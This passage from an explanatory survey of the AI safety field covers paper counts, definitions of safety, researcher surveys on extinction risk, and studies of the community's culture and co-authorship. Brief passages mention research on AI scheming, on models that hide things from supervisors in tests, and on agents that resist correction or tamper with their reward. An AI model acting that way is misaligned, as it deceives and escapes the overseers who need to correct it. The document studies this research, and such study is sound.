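Interpretability is the largest topic in the three-conference study, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which includes methods like the one used to train InstructGPT, has 457. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. These four topics account for 73% of the safety papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

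Few papers are on the subjects that occupied the founding circle. Over eight years, there are 27 papers on agent foundations, which continues MIRI's work on decision theory and self-modifying programs, and 8 on strategy and forecasting. There are 34 on scheming and deception, which is where Yudkowsky's example of a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise would now come. There are 9 on control, meaning ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and 5 on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

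The figures for small topics are rough. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, against 34 and 55 in the first study, although they covered more conferences. They stopped at 2025, which explains part of the difference. Each study also gave every paper a single main topic, so a paper on using interpretability to detect deception could have been counted under either topic.

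Conference records also miss much of the work closest to the founders' concerns, because researchers often publish it as preprints, company reports or posts on the Alignment Forum. One attempt to include preprints started with about 350 safety papers and added everything that cited at least three of them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes the resulting database of close to 4,000 papers. Its author, who was about a month into the field, suspected that most of them do little to prevent a catastrophe and that academics write them to build a reputation. The conference studies can't refute this impression. The three-conference team wanted to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judged it badly and that people sometimes disagreed as well.

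Silva and Oduro criticize safety papers for paying little attention to harms to people and social groups. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any such harm, against 78% of ethics abstracts. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field treats harms to some people as catastrophes and harms to others as mere bias.

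This result comes partly from their definition, which normally assigns work on social bias to ethics. To get around that, they looked at 254 papers about race in either class and recorded the vocabulary each abstract used. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

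They also counted only 28 safety papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Most of the growth has therefore been in work that rarely mentions either the founders' fears or the harms that concern ethics researchers. But abstracts don't reliably show why researchers did the work. Steinhardt's 2016 workshop call did not mention extinction either, even though two of the workshop's organisers worked at MIRI.

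### Broader definitions of safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) to show that safety research covers much more than existential risk. They feared that equating the two would keep out researchers with other motives, mislead the public and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

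The largest of their eight groups concerns noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when its images are corrupted or some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, along with the few that discuss existential risk directly. The review is good evidence that many researchers work on safety without thinking about extinction, but weaker evidence of how common that is. Searching for "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints.

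Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), shows how much the choice of sources matters. They point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone. They added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, including Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research papers, which brought the collection to 1,780. After comparing it with a similar number of ethics papers, they now described safety research as mainly an attempt to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities. That is much closer to how the founding circle saw its own work.

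The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes safety research as work that aims to make AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition covers robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment with human values. It normally excludes research agendas and most policy work, so read strictly, it would leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO used their labels to develop a classifier for all English-language AI research in its database.

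ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output had grown 312%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. Even a broad definition of safety can give such a small share because the total covers AI research of every kind. Roughly a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical use, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so the total includes work such as papers on reading X-rays, written by people nobody would expect to work on safety.

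*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a much smaller set of papers, limited to work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from five leading companies and six American universities. Of these papers, 12% were about safety, defined to include reliability. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with what happens once a product is in use, including subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

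Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a keyword search to count papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. The count at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but the share of such papers at the four general ones stayed around 8%.

| Source | Papers examined | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference study | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019 to mid-2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
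| Silva and Oduro | ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Strauss and colleagues | generative AI at 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |
| ETO | English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |

The flat line in Stanford HAI's data is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold rise at three of the same conferences. Responsible AI may have kept its share while researchers within it moved towards language models and misalignment. The counting method also affects the results. Stanford HAI's keywords for "security and safety" found 641 papers at six conferences in 2025, 23% more than in 2024. The language model found 744 safety papers at three of those conferences, twice as many as the year before. A fixed keyword list easily misses safety papers that use new vocabulary, which a language model can still identify. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety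 and Ethics Research*, which also examined how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together, combined the two methods. It used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to find candidates, which a language model then checked.

### Countries

Safety research in the broad sense now comes from far beyond the founders' bases in the Bay Area and Oxford. ETO's *AI safety* gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

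| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

The American lead is larger among the most cited articles, where the United States has 30% and China 16%. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). The definition is so broad that Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, is among the ten most prolific companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, and Strauss and colleagues found none of its papers in OpenAlex, the research database they used.

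ETO's earlier figures put the United States' share of safety articles at 30% for 2018 to 2023, but the fall to 21% in the newer figures is probably not real. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 articles, which is more than the newer total for the United States, even though the newer period drops a year with few articles and adds one with many. The most likely cause is that ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations between the two releases. Its figures also leave out articles published only in Chinese.

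Stanford HAI reports an even more abrupt change at the six conferences it covers. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of responsible AI papers fell from 788 to 394 for the United States and rose from 322 to 812 for China. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. But it would mean that American output halved in a year when the total grew by 19%, so it would be wise to wait for another year's data before reading much into it. Chinese researchers clearly contribute a large and growing part of this work. The country figures don't show whether these researchers share the founding circle's concern, because both sets include papers on biased credit scores or blurry photographs as well as papers on losing control of AI.

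## Surveys of AI researchers

Paper counts are a poor guide to what researchers believe. The best evidence comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, her team asked researchers who had published at leading conferences some of the same questions. Their answers help show whether opinion changed among researchers at large or only among those who moved into safety.

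### The AI Impacts surveys

The 2016 survey went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 Grace's team wrote to about 4,270 people, a random half of everyone who had published at those two conferences the year before, and 738 replied (17%). In October 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies (15%). The NeurIPS and ICML authors who replied held much the same views as the full sample, so adding venues probably did not distort comparisons with 2022.

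In all three surveys, respondents assumed that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022, some respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the 2016 results on outcomes and safety research.

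| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI | – | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of the same from inability to control AI | – | 10% | 10% |
| Respondents who wanted more priority for safety research | 48% | just under 70% | 70% |
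| Year by which machines had an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

These figures do not support Krueger's claim that existential risk became mainstream among AI researchers in 2022. They suggest that it was either already mainstream in 2016 or still not mainstream in late 2023. The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance both in 2016, when Krueger's colleagues were polite but indifferent, and in late 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the statement on extinction. The mean had fallen since 2022. Krueger may have noticed people starting to talk about a worry they already had, or met mainly those who had changed their minds.

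The surveys could easily miss people who, like Bengio, became alarmed because they came to expect superhuman AI sooner. Many respondents evidently made a similar adjustment between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for machines that beat people at everything moved 13 years earlier. But the long-running question is about the long term and has respondents assume that such machines will exist, so someone who now expects them in 10 years instead of 50 can give the same answer as before. A version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years might register the change, but Grace's team first used it in 2023.

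The surveys also reach different people each time. The conferences grew so fast that many of the 2023 respondents cannot have been publishing in 2016. The median could therefore have stayed steady even if established researchers became more worried, as long as newcomers were less worried.

Support for safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came before the summer of 2022, so ChatGPT and the 2023 statement cannot explain it. There was no survey between 2016 and 2022, so it is unclear whether the increase came before or after 2021. The increase also may not reflect fear of extinction, because Grace's team defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at minimising risks from AI. Their examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. In 2023 they gave some respondents a further example, reducing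 bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to the answers.

### Wording and response rates

The 5% figure is less reliable than the comparison between years. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI by any route but 10% for extinction through loss of control, which is only one of those routes and so cannot be more likely. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates.

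Forecasts of timing varied even more with the wording. Respondents in 2023 thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but they put the even chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* at 2116. The even chance came 17 years ahead when Grace's team named a probability and asked for a date, and 34 years ahead when they named dates and asked for probabilities. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw examples of improbable events with their odds.

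Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how the 2023 survey asked respondents about extinction. The question may have inflated the level of concern, since a person who had never considered extinction might write 5% simply because someone asked. This matters less for the trend, because a leading question should bias the answers by about the same amount each time.

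Another problem is that about 85% of the people Grace's team invited did not reply. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, so the results would be too high if such people were also more likely to reply. The team kept its invitations vague to avoid this, and offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. It also checked for differences between people more and less likely to respond, and found none big enough to change the results much.

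Answers from an audience at Harvard show how large the effect of self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered version of Grace's extinction question at a public event on the subject. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience were not AI researchers, and they answered more than two years later, but people who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

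### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Krueger's account also depends on a difference between what researchers thought and what they would say. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, respondents said whether they agreed with about 30 statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

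Of the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and those who identified as part of an underrepresented minority (53%). Some who disagreed commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. A majority (58%) thought that AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers.

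Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were sometimes far off. On average, they expected 47% of colleagues to agree that existing methods, with enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Two-thirds agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that these critics may be less likely to voice their views in public.

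On AGI, researchers' opinions were split nearly evenly, and their average guess about the split was also near the middle. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew the subject was controversial, which seems to count against the idea of a large, silent group of worried researchers. But the average guess was also between 47% and 51% on questions as different as anonymous peer review and whether language models understand language. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and widely scattered guesses also average out there. The average guess will therefore look accurate whenever a field is evenly divided, even if many individual guesses were wrong.

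The sample has biases. It covers about 5% of the people who met the publication requirement, and 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association.

Grace's team found another sign of a gap between researchers' own views and their opinion of other people's. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, yet 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Those answering the first question were probably thinking more of the general public than of colleagues. Still, researchers who associate worry with ignorance have a reason to keep quiet about their own concerns.

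### Whether sceptics know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether researchers doubt that AI poses an existential risk because they don't know the arguments for it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers were recruited through a safety fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended.

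He asked how well they knew four ideas from the alignment literature:

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising systems that people cannot easily check | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

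Field's abstract states that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the table shows that 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. The low figure for coherent extrapolated volition is unsurprising, since Yudkowsky himself had set the idea aside by 2013. More strikingly, a third of these experts knew little or nothing about the alignment problem two years after InstructGPT.

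Field describes two clusters of belief. The first is that AI is a tool without goals of its own, and that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. The second is that sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. People who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the first view. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

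Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers, who were both well read and worried, could account for part of this correlation. The cause may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so many accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the name.

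He also ran an experiment in which each participant was randomly assigned one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell, and another, used as a comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Participants also read for only about five minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how knowing the literature would affect their opinions.

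Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they thought a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### Surveys since 2023

Grace's team ran another survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace answered that the results "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog still listed no results at the start of 2026. Later surveys by other teams used different questions, so they cannot continue the series.

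In the largest survey, a University College London team questioned 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the thousands of answers by hand. They concluded in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalypse.

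This does not contradict Grace's results, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name something more likely as their main worry. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace criticised the London survey's methods, noting that only 4% of the people invited had responded and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She was defending her own survey, but a low response rate makes it harder to know whom the answers represent.

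Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 Grace's team had asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to measure any change, because a researcher could want the leading companies to slow down while welcoming faster progress everywhere else.

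In July 2026, 1,171 staff at those companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said he signed partly to "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. The list of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues declined to sign or never saw the statement. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025.

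The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader panel that includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That threshold is far below extinction, so the forecast gives almost no indication of how likely the same experts think extinction is.

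### Concern without a change of work

In 2023 Grace's team summarised Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked respondents about it. A majority considered it a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%). Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time. That year only 1.5% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were about safety.

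A researcher can reasonably call a problem important and not work on it. The value of the work also depends on the chance of progress, which is lower for a harder problem, and on whether the work has to happen now. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Someone who expects AGI to come from methods nobody has invented may doubt that experiments on today's models will help, much as Karnofsky doubted the value of early theory in 2012.

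Michael and colleagues point out that career concerns may also lead young researchers to avoid a topic they consider important, if they think the community does not value it and reviewers will reject their papers. The discouraged students in Krueger's account were in this position. The 70% of Grace's respondents who agreed that *society* should give safety research more priority took no such risk by saying so.

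Thus, in 2023, far more researchers took the alignment problem seriously than worked on it. The field could grow several times over without anyone else becoming worried, if some of these people came to see the work as practical and good for their careers. This fits Krueger's argument that language models made alignment useful better than his claim that fear of extinction spread through the profession. But Grace's published results end in October 2023, just before the annual number of safety papers more than tripled, and some of the people who wrote those papers may have changed their minds after that.

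## Studies of the community's culture and collaborations

Surveys record what individual researchers believe, but not whom they work with or how they check one another's ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues at Princeton examined both in the part of the field closest to the founding circle. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday.

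Ahmed had been meeting effective altruists and people worried about existential risk since her doctoral years at Berkeley. They seemed to her a close-knit group on the fringe of academia. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving such people large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview, she recalled that some grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a term, and that the professors thought of the grants as ordinary research money and did not look into the ideas behind them. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

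Ahmed and her colleagues call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. According to a summary published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they examined four practices that sustain it: building the community online through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions.

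The study opens with an imaginary student who is uneasy about the technology she is learning to build. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at a company that makes language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members have posted. Eventually she notices that one community has guided most of her big decisions and also influences companies, universities, the press and politicians. The four practices support one another. Forecasts that powerful AI is close make the work urgent, which gives researchers a reason to post on a forum instead of waiting for reviewers, and prizes draw in newcomers.

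In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most of the people her team came across in the community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and that they had read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. The community also has its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. Ahmed thinks it uses such institutions as other interest groups always have, and does not think it has corrupted them.

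Particle physicists and the critics of AI safety are also epistemic communities, so being one is not a fault in itself. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf added that earlier reviewers elsewhere had thought some of the work was too negative about the community or generalized too broadly about people. Critics object to much the same arrangement in AI safety, where sympathetic colleagues check each other's arguments. This doesn't make the study wrong, but a comparison with another young field would have made it more persuasive.

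Ahmed makes a more specific complaint about disclosure, saying that she and her colleagues have seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Readers can't take such a link into account if they don't know about it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she also worries that newspaper readers mistake a niche view for the consensus, since about a fifth of the people on recent TIME lists of influential people in AI came from the safety field.

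Her study describes the community as it was around 2022. People outside it now write most of the safety papers at the big conferences, and her findings may not apply to them.

### Insularity and its defenders

Transformer argues that the inner community is too closed. Its funders, researchers and company staff often know each other socially, and some are housemates or couples. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. But someone who tests a company's model may still find it awkward to publish something that embarrasses a friend, and a funder who hears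 the same opinion from five people may not realise they all got it from one another.

Critics cite mechanistic interpretability as an example of the effects of insularity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of grant-makers and Anthropic's leaders. Specialists in natural language processing complained that newcomers to the field ignored mainstream venues and so kept rediscovering existing methods. Insularity cannot fully explain the interest, though, because interpretability is also popular at the big conferences, where outside reviewers decide what to accept.

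Some insiders share the general worry. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post first drafted in December 2022, warned that recruits might believe AI risk was important without understanding why or having heard strong arguments against that view.

One reply is that the field has no time for the usual procedures. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". A warning about a model is less useful once the developer has replaced that model. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and overloaded reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post their work before review.

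This is a good argument for publishing before review, but not for skipping review altogether. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine-learning venues. Only one, that they were too busy, has to do with speed. They also said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they did not know how to write such papers.

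A second defence is that the forums do review work, and more frankly than journals. The public corrections to McAleese's headcount give this some support. But the Alignment Forum admits people only after they earn existing members' trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, so the people most likely to reject a shared assumption are the least likely to be members. Krueger has also written that some claims on LessWrong convince established academics that its users are very confident and know very little.

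Defenders can add that academia shut them out first. Krueger says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Public funding agencies showed little interest, so researchers turned to donors who shared their fears. This history explains how the separate institutions arose, but it is a weaker reason for keeping them apart now that safety is, in Saphra's words, a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

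Insiders don't all agree, either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the community should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to such views was stronger than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to estimate how common each view is, but their answers show that not everyone in the field repeats the same opinions. People who disagree about strategy can still share an untested assumption about how soon powerful AI will come.

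Moving research into AI companies does not solve the problem. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and people avoided projects that they expected the company to block. Another former researcher said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks.

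### Scheming, ape language and standards of evidence

A shared worry can also affect how researchers interpret their own experiments. A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer makes this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works towards aims its users do not share. The paper compares this work to research in the 1970s, when several teams reported that apes had learned to use language. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Nim, later reviewed his recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

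"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" (2025) warns that researchers worried about AI "may be naturally prone to over-interpret" results as signs of rogue behaviour. It says that most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour were written by a small, overlapping set of people from a tight-knit community that had already argued AGI could be near. It takes the possibility of scheming seriously and calls for better evidence.

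If a model in a test writes that it will hide something from its supervisors, it may be scheming, or it may be playing along with a story that the test's instructions suggested. Running the same test without the suggestive wording would help tell which, but a researcher who already expects scheming is more likely to skip that step. However, a small group of authors is normal in a subject this small. Researchers can also be biased against finding scheming, for example in a company that wants to release its model. The ape comparison shows readers what mistake to look for, but they still have to judge each experiment on its own design.

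Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims need stricter standards than ordinary machine learning claims. Safety researchers often have to show that a system will *not* do something, even when people try to make it, whereas most AI papers show that a system can do something. The system may also behave differently if it detects the test. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% matters most when a failure would be catastrophic. Navaie proposes eight principles, which include registering hypotheses in advance, publishing failed experiments, and having at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim.

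In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were on subjects where attacking a model is the point of the research. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim.

One person coded these ten papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the last result runs from zero to 28%. The measure is also harsh, because a paper announcing a new finding can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, so the rate would probably be low in any field. A fairer test would count later replications and compare alignment with the rest of machine learning. Navaie's advice to treat safety results as provisional until someone has tried to break them is still sensible, and researchers can follow it without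 slowing down if they post results at once and label them untested.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

The community's distance from AI ethics, the study of harms from deployed AI such as bias, unfairness and lack of accountability, is easier to measure. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published from 2020 to 2025, and narrowed them to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety if all the keywords it matched came from their safety list, pure ethics if all came from their ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They then labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

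Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one group. They looked at people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups is counted in each group's figure but only once in the total. Out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of the links would have been between the groups.

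These numbers leave no room for a third group, yet mixed authors are the largest one:

| Label | Papers | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (45%) | 1,233 (27%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (46%) | 1,003 (22%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9%) | 2,328 (51%) |

Roytburg and Miller must have either left mixed authors out of the calculation or counted each with the nearer camp, and the second is more likely. Leaving them out would have given a homophily of 100%, because under their definition any paper written jointly by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. Many of the people included in the 83.1% figure have therefore probably published on both sides.

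The 51% of researchers whose work was mixed is hard to reconcile with a community split into two separate camps. A researcher who picked two topics at random from those of the 6,442 papers would be classed as mixed 59% of the time, and one who picked more topics would be classed as mixed more often. The lower actual figure suggests that researchers specialise, but not very strictly.

However, a researcher needs only one keyword from the other list to be labeled mixed, and some of the keywords are very broad. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety keywords, and "transparency" and "misinformation" count as ethics keywords. A researcher who checks hiring software for bias and calls this validation could be labeled mixed without ever having spoken to a safety researcher. The data are consistent with two groups that mostly work separately, with a large, loosely defined middle ground between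 them.

The paper's abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the figure in the results is for authors. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people would therefore connect the whole network whether or not the two fields were at odds.

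Another of their tests had a similar result. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This shows some separation between the two groups, but such a chain connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

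### Present harms and founding ideas

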